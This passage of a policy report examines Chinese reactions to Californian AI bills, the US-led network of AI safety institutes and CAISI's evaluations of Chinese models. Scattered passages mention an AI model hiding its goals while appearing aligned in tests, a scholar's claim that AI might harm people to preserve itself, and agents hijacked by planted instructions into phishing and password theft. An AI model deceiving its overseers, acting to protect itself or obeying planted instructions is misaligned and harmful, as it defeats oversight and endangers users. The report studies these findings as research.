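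American think tanks have more influence on the two team papers. All 19 references in the first are in English, and the 33 in the second include no Chinese publication. The second even cites an article from the Carnegie Endowment in Washington on China's AI diplomacy. The harsh verdict on Memorandum 11 directly follows the views of Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that the framework would depend on its implementation and that Congress and the White House had come to distrust each other on AI. The Chinese team's doubts about the American commitment therefore partly repeat his.

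This weakens the papers as independent evidence about Washington, but the American sources did not determine their conclusions. Yao and colleagues also quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought the June order struck the right balance, and an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who feared that officials could use the order's vague standards against companies they disliked. The authors could have drawn a friendlier or more hostile reading from such varied sources. Their argument about tiered access relies least on these sources. They credit it to nobody else, and it is also where they depart furthest from the text of the orders.

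## Chinese commentary on California's frontier bills

The Fudan scholars Cai and Wang used their count of AI bills in American state legislatures to explain why Washington wanted to override the states. Chinese writing on what California wanted from a frontier law is much harder to find. A search turns up a handful of news reports and one translated article, and the opinions in them come from people in North America.

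### What the searches found

Fourteen Chinese-language web searches in late 2026 found no comment by a Chinese scholar, corporate institute or law firm on SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, or SB 53, which he signed in 2025. The queries combined bill numbers and translated titles with the names of likely commentators, such as the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and Tencent's research institute.

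These search results are weak evidence of silence because most were English-language pages and none came from Chinese journals or WeChat, where Chinese law firms and corporate institutes publish much of their analysis. A Tencent briefing on SB 1047 could easily exist there. Zhang also had a professional reason to read the bill. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Zhang led one of two expert drafts of a national AI law, both with provisions on frontier safety.

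Another place to check is *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter in which the Beijing-based group Concordia AI collects what Chinese experts write about AI risk. Issue 17 covers the months in 2024 when California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it, but does not mention the bill. The editors shortened their summaries because so much had happened, so they may have left out a minor comment, but they would probably have included one by a prominent scholar.

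The same issue reports plenty of Chinese interest in the dangers that SB 1047 addressed. On 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, the standards committee TC260 published a framework that listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI among the risks of AI. A few days earlier, Andrew Yao and other scientists had met in Venice and proposed that frontier developers show their national authorities that they were not crossing red lines. California was considering a similar requirement. If Chinese experts did ignore the bill, indifference to catastrophic risk is unlikely to be the reason.

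### The press and SB 1047

Four Chinese publications covered SB 1047 in August and September 2024. The fullest account is *加州AI法案让硅谷陷入“分裂”* ("California AI bill splits Silicon Valley"), which Zhuo Ran and Wang Yi (2024) wrote for the Chinese edition of Global Times shortly before the final vote. They explain the amendments of 19 August, which narrowed the civil penalties, removed the penalty for perjury and dropped a planned Frontier Model Division. They quote or paraphrase eight named people, none of whom works in China. These include the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi.

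CGTN's *California governor vetoes AI safety bill amid industry pushback* (2024) summarizes American reactions to the veto, as does a report that China Daily (2024) hosts on the World Internet Conference's website. The two reports are so similar that they probably share news agency copy. Alibaba and Tencent helped found the conference, a Beijing-based organization, but the report includes no comment from either company. The remaining text is a translated article by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in the Chinese edition of Fortune.

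| Provision of SB 1047 | Fortune China | Zhuo and Wang | CGTN | China Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost or computing threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety testing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Developer liability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | No | No | No | No |

Liability is the only provision that all four mention. The reporters were covering a dispute over legislation, and this was the provision that American developers had most reason to oppose.

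The news reports either relay Wiener's account of the bill's motive or state its purpose in neutral terms. CGTN writes that it aimed to prevent "catastrophic harm". A subheading in the Global Times article describes the bill, without attribution, as intended both to avoid risk and to promote innovation. This is the closest the reports come to treating the bill as a product of sincere concern, though one subheading is weak evidence for that reading.

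The four texts contain only one accusation about motives, and it concerns the bill's defeat. In the China Daily report, the American campaigner Teri Olle, of Economic Security California Action, attributes the outcome to the influence of a "deep-pocketed tech industry". No one in the texts claims that large companies wanted the bill in order to shut out small ones, which would have been awkward to argue because the reporters themselves note that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. No one suggests that California hoped to write rules for other countries either.

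Global Times was much harsher about Biden's October 2023 order, in the English-language report that relied on Chinese observers and experts, than about SB 1047. The simplest explanation is that Biden's order mentioned adversaries, whereas a state legislature doesn't conduct foreign policy. The comparison is also weak evidence against the suspicion that Chinese outlets reserve hostile coverage for Chinese readers, because the Chinese-language article is the neutral one.

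None of the reporters concludes that competition with China defeated SB 1047, although their reports contain some support for that reading. Zhuo and Wang relay critics' warning that the bill would benefit America's competitors, of which China is the most obvious, and both veto reports mention fears for American competitiveness. The reasons the reporters give from Newsom's letter are different, such as harm to innovation. CGTN muddles one of these reasons, saying that Newsom objected to uniform standards for "all AI systems" although its previous paragraph explains that the bill targeted models costing more than $100 million.

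### Fei-Fei Li in translation

Fei-Fei Li's *‘The Godmother of AI’* (2024), her case against SB 1047, appeared in the American edition of Fortune on 6 August. Four days later, Fortune China published a translation with the translator's name, the English text underneath and a statement that the opinions were Li's alone.

Li objects that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused it. No developer can foresee every use, she argues, so developers would become defensive. She also objects to the shutdown capability, which she calls a "kill switch". She says programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if they feared that someone might turn it off, and universities would suffer most because they depend on open models for teaching and research. She considers the $100 million threshold arbitrary. Academic models fall below it today, but the bill would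 cover them if the United States gave universities the computing power she thinks they need. She adds that the bill would do nothing about bias or deepfakes.

Li's arguments all concern American interests. She recalls urging President Biden to adopt a "moonshot mentality" towards American AI, and she offers to work with Wiener on a better bill. The translator made this national perspective more explicit by changing "our country's" AI education and "our AI ecosystem" to America's (美国的). Chinese readers learn what a leading California scientist thinks is good for the United States, which could even give them a reason to hope for the opposite outcome.

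The Chinese headline also drops the word "well-intended", which the English headline uses to describe the bill. The body of the translation still says that the intention behind the legislation is good (初衷是好的). A coder who read only headlines would miss this sentence, which is the article's clearest statement about motive. It supports a sincere-concern reading of the bill, but that reading is Li's and not that of anyone in China.

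The translation does show that an editor expected Chinese business readers to be interested. Li was born in China and is famous there, and a magazine with an American parent can fill its pages cheaply with the parent's articles. An editor with no opinion of SB 1047 would have had nearly as much reason to run the piece as one who agreed with all of it. Translations can reveal what Chinese editors think, because they sometimes let a foreign author make a point they would rather not sign themselves, but they have no need to do that to criticize a Californian bill.

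The translation could be more informative alongside other evidence, such as an editor's introduction applying Li's argument to Chinese law, or a Chinese scholar citing her against strict rules at home. Fortune China's choice of articles to translate might also help. On 15 August the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answered Li in the same American magazine with *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He expressed respect for her work but disagreed with her about the bill. If, over many such disputes, Fortune China translated Li's critics less often than her allies, that would begin to show a preference.

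Translated arguments also get repeated, which can make one opinion look like several. The Global Times article's sentence on bias and deepfakes and its explanation of a kill switch match the Fortune China translation character for character. Zhuo and Wang probably took the wording from the magazine, although two translators using the same software could also have produced it. They describe the 19 August amendments and then repeat objections that Li published two weeks before the amendments, without saying which still applied. Both veto reports mention Li as a supporter of Newsom's decision. Li, a Stanford professor, therefore appears in all four texts, none of which includes a commentator based in China.

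### SB 53 and the laws after it

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. The California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), says the law further establishes the state as "a world leader in safe, secure, and trustworthy artificial intelligence", a line that a suspicious reader could have used. No Chinese report of the signing turned up.

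The comparison with the veto is lopsided for that reason, and a fuller search might correct it. News value might also explain the difference, since SB 53 was milder and less publicly disputed than SB 1047, which had divided famous scientists and drawn in Pelosi and Elon Musk. Timing doesn't explain it, because both decisions came two days before China's National Day holiday.

Chinese coverage of California's next AI laws suggests that SB 53 had made little impression. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on the independent auditing of AI. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that one sets criteria for designating verification organizations, while the other requires a state registry of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from then on. It mentions the 2024 veto but not SB 53. The technology news site IT Home announced America's first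 AI safety law in its headline, although SB 53 had been in force for eight months. Newsom's office had described only the new auditing measures as a first.

Neither report assigns a motive. IT Home quotes Newsom at length and adds no Chinese view. Xinhua reports that a software trade association objected, fearing a separate Californian regime, and that OpenAI supported both bills and wanted Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. OpenAI had taken the opposite position in 2024, so a writer who suspected large developers of using regulation against smaller rivals would have had better material this time, but Xinhua does not comment on the change.

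Like California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The fourteen searches did not cover the New York and Illinois laws, so it is unclear how they have been received in China.

### A whistleblower clause

A Chinese model AI law may show the influence of California's bills. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, published the third version of the draft on 29 March 2025. According to issue 20 of *AI Safety in China*, a new Article 70 would protect people who report potential major harms, security risks or violations such as falsified safety assessments. Companies would have to set up internal reporting systems, the central government would open its own channels, and retaliation would carry penalties.

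Concordia AI writes that the whistleblower clause echoes draft Californian legislation and may indicate "mutual learning". The dates allow for this. The second version of the model law appeared in April 2024, before the public fight over SB 1047, and Global Times had listed whistleblower protection among that bill's provisions for Chinese readers. By March 2025, SB 53 was also before the legislature. But the link is Concordia's inference, and Zhou's group could have found a model in other fields of law, where whistleblower clauses are common.

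## Security scholars on the US AI Safety Institute and its network

Unlike a Californian bill, the US AI Safety Institute was partly an instrument of foreign policy, and Chinese scholars of international security wrote about it that way. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed bodies that work on the safety of advanced models. China was not included. Gao Longxu's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) previewed the meeting for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and three colleagues reviewed the text.

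### One briefing, several motives

Gao begins with the dangers of frontier models and treats them as real, with no suggestion that Western governments invented them. Gao warns that people could misuse the models to develop biological and chemical weapons or to wage information war. Gao also cites OpenAI's o1, which had a "medium" risk rating. It could help plan a biological attack, and in tests it had appeared to follow human intentions while hiding its own goals. Gao concludes that developers should be required to have testers deliberately attack such models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) before anyone uses them.

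Much of the rest of Gao's paper lists policy tools: labels for AI-generated content, mutual recognition of test results, shared datasets and work with international standards bodies. Gao does not ask who gains from them. Gao expects governments to agree on common rules for the riskiest uses and keep their own rules for the rest, which would also reduce costs for companies that operate in several countries.

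The briefing is much more pessimistic about the network's politics. Gao predicts that the meeting will intensify bloc formation. In Gao's view, common standards and shared laboratories could turn the G7 countries and their partners into an exclusive network of countries that want to stay dominant in core technologies. Technology would move easily within a "core circle", while countries in an "outer circle" would face stricter checks. The fear of exclusion fits the hegemony reading, and the claim that these countries want to stay dominant in technology fits the competition reading.

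Gao says that grading models by risk would make Western systems more transparent but would also burden outsiders with extra procedures. Gao does not call the tests a pretext. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative also asks for tiered management, so the objection is probably to who sets the grades rather than to grading itself.

Gao's last prediction is "governance involution" (治理内卷), from a popular Chinese word for ever greater effort with no gain. Governments would compete for discourse power by holding summits and issuing declarations that nobody enforces. Gao accuses all countries of vanity more than of a plan to dominate. This prediction fits poorly with the forecast of an exclusive bloc, because a network that produces only symbolic declarations can't do much to keep anyone out.

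All 19 of Gao's references are in English, and the passage on o1 cites a Carnegie Endowment article. Gao relies least on Western authors in the two suspicious paragraphs about bloc formation, which cite only an article on European regulation.

### The forecasts and what followed

Gao was right about coordination, though it has been on a smaller scale than predicted in the briefing. The group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluating models, according to NIST. The American and British institutes also tested a Chinese model together in July 2026. Gao had expected discussion of an agreement with some binding force and a cross-border incident response system, but the published list provides neither.

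The bloc has only partly formed. China remained outside the network, and two members have jointly tested an outsider's product, which is close to what Gao described. But the network included Kenya and Singapore from the start, and its core members have not stayed very united, since Washington's June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models also applied to allies.

Evidence of technical barriers comes from Washington, not from the network. After the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, reported on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Such a ban would be a barrier based on a test, but it would be an American law rather than the kind of shared standard Gao feared.

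The prediction of involution looked accurate in February 2025, when the Paris summit produced no concrete safety protocols, unlike the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul, as issue 19 of *AI Safety in China* noted. China has itself added to the number of summits by combining its Shanghai conference with a high-level meeting on global AI governance. The expectation of weak enforcement has proved less accurate, because the EU AI Office, which represents the EU in meetings of safety institutes, has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

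### Why China was absent

Gao writes about countries outside the alliance but never discusses why China was one of them. Elmgren and Guest took up that question in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* in the week of the meeting. Formal conditions don't explain why the hosts did not invite China. China had attended the Seoul summit without signing the statement that launched the network, but Kenya had not signed it either. The hosts invited Kenya and Australia although neither had an institute.

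The two researchers also see reasons inside China. New bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the national institute. A government that wants to lead AI governance may not want to copy a British and American invention. And if Beijing built an institute on a Western model, Washington might still refuse it entry to the network.

The risk of an embarrassing refusal could strongly deter Beijing from building an institute in order to join. Let *b* be the benefit of a seat, *c* the embarrassment of a refusal, and *p* the chance of admission. Building the institute makes sense only if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*). If *c* is three times *b*, Beijing needs to be more than 75% sure of admission. If it wanted the seat but put its chances at 50%, it would stay away and look uninterested to outsiders. Its absence would then make the network look more like a bloc, whatever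 the other members had intended.

Some prominent Chinese scientists did want to join the network. In July 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute that would take part in it. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute that October. Three months after the San Francisco meeting, a coalition of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks presented CnAISDA in Paris as China's counterpart. People who saw the network only as a tool against China would have had little reason to seek a place in it.

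In 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist. The Wire China expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. Elmgren and Guest had named the academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, among the people who might help lead a Chinese safety institute. Huang has written about the risks of advanced AI for years and predicts that "physical control" will be impossible once AI surpasses humans in perception and cognition.

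The American safety institute belonged to the same department. Even if the department had sound security grounds for the listing, Chinese scientists could reasonably doubt that its testers and export-control officials had separate aims. The blacklisting supports Gao's forecast of exclusion better than anything the network did, although a different part of the government imposed it, using a much older policy tool.

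### What CAISI published about Chinese models

A month after the Commerce Department announced the change from AISI to CAISI, Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to study Chinese frontier models and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Communist Party talking points. This directive was stronger evidence of rivalry than the removal of "safety" from the center's name. The later change to CAISSI is much weaker evidence, because the order on "super intelligence" affected other agencies too. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to change its communications and digital systems.

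NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

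The hijacking test would matter to any company that uses the model, including a Chinese one. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese reader who called the report a move in a race would be agreeing with how Lutnick presented it.

| Model | Published | Capability | Other main finding |
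|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models, 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at release, behind leading US models | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
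| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a similar US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | Blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack; top US models, 28.5 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking |

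The later evaluations are less political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* included a chart of censorship in four languages, but its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covered only capability and cost. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and asked why it had lost two leaders since April. CAISI probably would not have dropped the test that most embarrassed Chinese developers if its only purpose had been to discredit their models.

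Some of the findings also favoured the Chinese developers. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the center judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. It also thought the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. A Chinese critic could still object that all five evaluations examined Chinese models and used American ones as the standard for comparison.

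The most disputed figure is DeepSeek V4's lag of eight months. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates models' abilities from their test results, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with American models only two months old. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing the results, but the set could still favor one side. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

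The same formula shows why Chinese and American headlines about the gap can differ so much. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.8%, only about three points higher. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind. It used a different measure five months later, but a small difference in scores is compatible with a lag of many months.

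Britain's institute provides a partial check. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a model four months older, so the two institutes agree on this point.

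### How Chinese officials and editors answered

Chinese officials had avoided the subject before CAISI published anything. In July 2025 reporters obtained a memo showing that US officials had tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 for agreement with Beijing's positions. According to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025), the Chinese embassy spoke about China's system of AI governance and did not address the memo. To dispute the result, the embassy would have had to either deny that the models follow official positions or defend the practice to an American audience.

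Beijing's angriest statements of 2026 concerned distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. US officials had threatened to investigate Chinese companies for distilling American models, and perhaps to impose sanctions. On 27 July, four days after the joint test of Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) called the American conduct "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) repeated the charge in English. In September the Foreign Ministry dismissed as smears an advisory on distillation from three US security agencies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

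The Commerce Ministry's complaint fits the competition reading better, even though it uses the word "hegemonic", because it accuses Washington of wanting to suppress Chinese companies with sanctions, not of wanting to write China's rules. The statement doesn't mention CAISI, although the ministry had a reason to dispute its figures. The ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on distillation, and a lag of eight months would leave plenty of time for it. These statements don't contain a direct official answer to any of the evaluations, though one may exist in Chinese.

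The new-media arm of the Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* (文化纵横, 2026) came closer to the subject of testing when it translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report urges the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. In a preface, the editors say that the report's various "security threats" are ultimately a means of lobbying the US government to suppress China (打压中国). They attribute American alarm to the spread of cheap Chinese models, which they say threatens a hegemony built on control of the world's software, payments and communications. They also warn readers that the report does not represent objective fact.

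This reading is clearly about competition and leaves no room for sincere concern. It is also a judgement on a think tank's proposal, not on tests the government had already run. The business site Huxiu republished the translation under a headline that turns the warning into a compliment, saying that American hawks have made a rare admission of losing ground on two fronts. The site's summary repeats the risk figures without objection, including DeepSeek-R1's score of 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%.

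Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* treated an evaluation as ordinary news. Its short report, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), gave the model's score as 32.2% and the American average as 76.2%. The newspaper has more freedom than mainland outlets, so its coverage is weak evidence of how they would have handled the result.

### The technical work on its own terms

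Chinese experts who distrusted American motives could still find the testing useful. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, had its own reasons to want an evaluation regime. According to Elmgren and Guest, in June 2024 it called AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover. In May 2026 CISS, which had published Gao's warning about blocs, held a seminar on frontier risks and room for cooperation with the United States. Tsinghua CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) lists participants from CAICT and the Chinese military's National Defense University. Two months later CISS co-hosted a closed-door discussion of evaluation and standards, described in Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

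Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, was a reviewer of Gao's briefing. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, Xiao (2026) argues that the two countries are starting to agree that AI safety is important, and that dialogue can build technical confidence even while they compete. Xiao was writing for foreign readers shortly before planned official talks, when a friendly tone also suited Beijing. But the position is consistent with the 2024 briefing, which raised concerns about exclusion from the testing and never called the testing pointless.

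The actions of Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, may be better evidence than any essay, because the company delayed a release. On 17 July CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2 would help users develop software exploits. Four weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also published the model's score on ExploitBench, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. CAISI and the British institute had used that benchmark to test Kimi K3.

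Neither step proves American influence. ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, and a company whose model can break into software has its own reasons for caution. The score also helped Z.ai advertise its model as close to the American frontier. But to do that, Z.ai needed a test that customers and rivals would trust, and it was willing to use one that the American government had just used to rank a Chinese competitor well behind.

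## Interviews, collected statements and dialogues

Xiao's essay and Gao's briefing each give one scholar's view. To learn what Chinese experts think more widely, researchers have collected public statements, compared official documents and interviewed experts. Regular discussions of AI between some Chinese and American scholars are another source. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 contain plenty of evidence about whether Chinese experts fear advanced AI, but very little about whether they believe Western governments fear it. These questions are separate because, as with Xi's remarks on loss of control, someone who fears the technology may still distrust Western motives.

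### Collected statements and documents

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, gathered public statements by policymakers and technical experts. For the Chinese half, they searched for "artificial general intelligence" (通用人工智能, or AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and related terms such as "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They prioritized officials and scholars who advise them. They found that Chinese experts worried about many of the same dangers as American experts. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist in Guangzhou, wrote that AI systems might harm people to protect their own survival. Zhang Ya-Qin compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium.

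Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, and they call their method subjective. Their paper includes twelve Chinese quotations. If a thousand senior Chinese experts had spoken publicly about AI, a searcher could have found twelve such quotations whether 5% or 50% of the experts were worried. Four of the twelve come from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and two concern politically forbidden content rather than catastrophe. None is about why Western governments regulate AI.

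Sheehan's 2024 article describes how concern about AI safety spread from Chinese scientists to the party leadership. In 2021 Gao Wen co-authored a paper on the risks of AGI. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on frontier safety. That October, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-authored a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warning of possible human extinction and urging large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 the head of Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined Chinese and Western scientists in signing a statement on AI red lines.

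Readers can check each step of this account, but it isn't based on a sample of scientists, so it can't show how many disagreed or never raised the subject. Sheehan himself cites contrary evidence, noting that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research and that policy advisers often quoted a Communist Party saying, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

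The studies also share sources. Wasil and Durgin quote the 2021 paper, which says that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. An undated newsletter article, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, discusses what appears to be the same paper but attributes it to another co-author, Huang Tiejun. Logogram finds the paper meandering and sometimes confused. One paragraph describes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, and the next calls this extremely difficult. The paper's warning is also conditional, so a scientist can agree with it without expecting an intelligence explosion soon. In 2024 Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

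Logogram also gives reasons to be cautious about such statements. Well-connected experts avoid contradicting party guidelines, some may be repeating what they were told to say, and others may want to join a global class of farsighted scientists. But it argues that the statements are probably not staged for foreigners, because most of its sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to audiences in China.

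What the speakers' institutions do is a better test than what the speakers say. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory produces some of China's best safety research. Huang once signed a call for a six-month pause in training the largest models, yet the Beijing academy he chairs has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua has warned about unreliable AI for years, but he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

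Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* and coded 430 passages by the risk or policy tool discussed. Two of them then rated how closely the countries agreed on each topic and settled their own disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often the two raters agreed, so readers can't tell how much the ratings depend on who made them.

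They found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about AI, but only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or hacking. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft. CAICT tested models for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as forbidden content, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Order 14110 instead focused on how much AI adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already do with the internet.

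Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This makes their Chinese texts better evidence of real concern than statements written for a summit. However, 13 of the 30 Chinese documents came from companies, and some of the similar wording may come from reading American work rather than from shared fear. A Tencent white paper, for example, cites American model evaluations.

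Both sides of the comparison are now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, especially Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked before the paper appeared. On the Chinese side, Siddiqui and colleagues found only some concern about models that evade human control, but TC260's September 2026 list goes further and includes deception and autonomous disobedience.

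### Asking the experts

*How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks* (Xu and Castro, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 experts in China and five in Britain, conducted between March and June 2024. Xu and Castro chose people from universities, research institutes, companies and consultancies for their knowledge of AI, and spoke to each for about an hour. Participants could choose between one recorded interview and several short, unrecorded conversations, and all were kept anonymous. People are likely to be franker under these conditions than in a signed article, although a cautious Chinese expert might still hold back with researchers from a foreign think tank.

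Xu and Castro asked "What worries you most about AI safety?" and coded only each person's first answer. Across both countries, 17 people named unsafe or unreliable systems, four named harm to society and three named existential threats. So at most three of the 19 Chinese experts first named the kind of danger described in the statements Wasil and Durgin collected. The others may have shared that worry but not mentioned it first.

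Twenty of the 24 interviewees named geopolitical uncertainty as a barrier to cooperation, making it the most common answer. Only five were British, so at least 15 of the 19 Chinese experts named it. All the Chinese interviewees wanted the United Nations, or another institution open to every country, to take the lead. They tended to group Britain with the United States and did not see Britain as a suitable go-between. One said the United States seemed to prefer reaching consensus with its allies first, and warned against "exclusive small circles".

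That warning expresses the fear of exclusion found in the hegemony reading, but it doesn't show that the speaker thought Western concern was fake. A government that was truly afraid of AI might well begin with the allies it found easiest to persuade. Xu and Castro don't report asking why Western governments write AI rules. A follow-up study could ask Chinese experts why they think Biden issued Order 14110 and why they think China wrote its own rules. The second answer would help distinguish distrust of Washington from a low opinion of governments in general.

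| Study | Material | Chinese fear of AI | Chinese belief in Western concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and Durgin | Statements chosen because they acknowledge grave risks | Some influential experts are afraid; no estimate of how many | No evidence |
| Sheehan | Papers, speeches and party documents | Growing among scientists and reaching the leadership | Notes that each country has reason to suspect the other |
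| Siddiqui and colleagues | 44 policy and company documents | Clear on reliability, weaker on dangerous capabilities | No direct evidence |
| Xu and Castro | 19 interviews in China | Most named unsafe systems first, at most three existential threats | Complaints about exclusion, but no question on motive |

The gap in the last column matters because Sheehan treats "mutual recognition of a common threat" as a precondition for even narrow technical cooperation. He cites the precedent of the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. If each country is afraid but thinks the other is pretending, the recognition isn't mutual, even if researchers collect many worried statements from both sides.

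All of this work predates Trump's return to office, except the final paper by Siddiqui and colleagues. In the summer of 2024, China had no counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, and its models were well behind the American ones. The evidence that China's leaders worry about AI is much stronger now that Xi has spoken publicly of loss of control. But American policy has given Chinese experts more reason to doubt that Washington still shares the worry.

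### The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

Scholars who regularly meet Americans have a better basis than most for judging American motives. Tsinghua's CISS, which published Gao's warning about blocs, has held a Track II dialogue with Brookings on AI and international security since October 2019. In these unofficial talks, scholars and former officials meet without authority to negotiate. By Tsinghua's count, the two sides have held 14 rounds, and each has published three reports on what AI terms mean.

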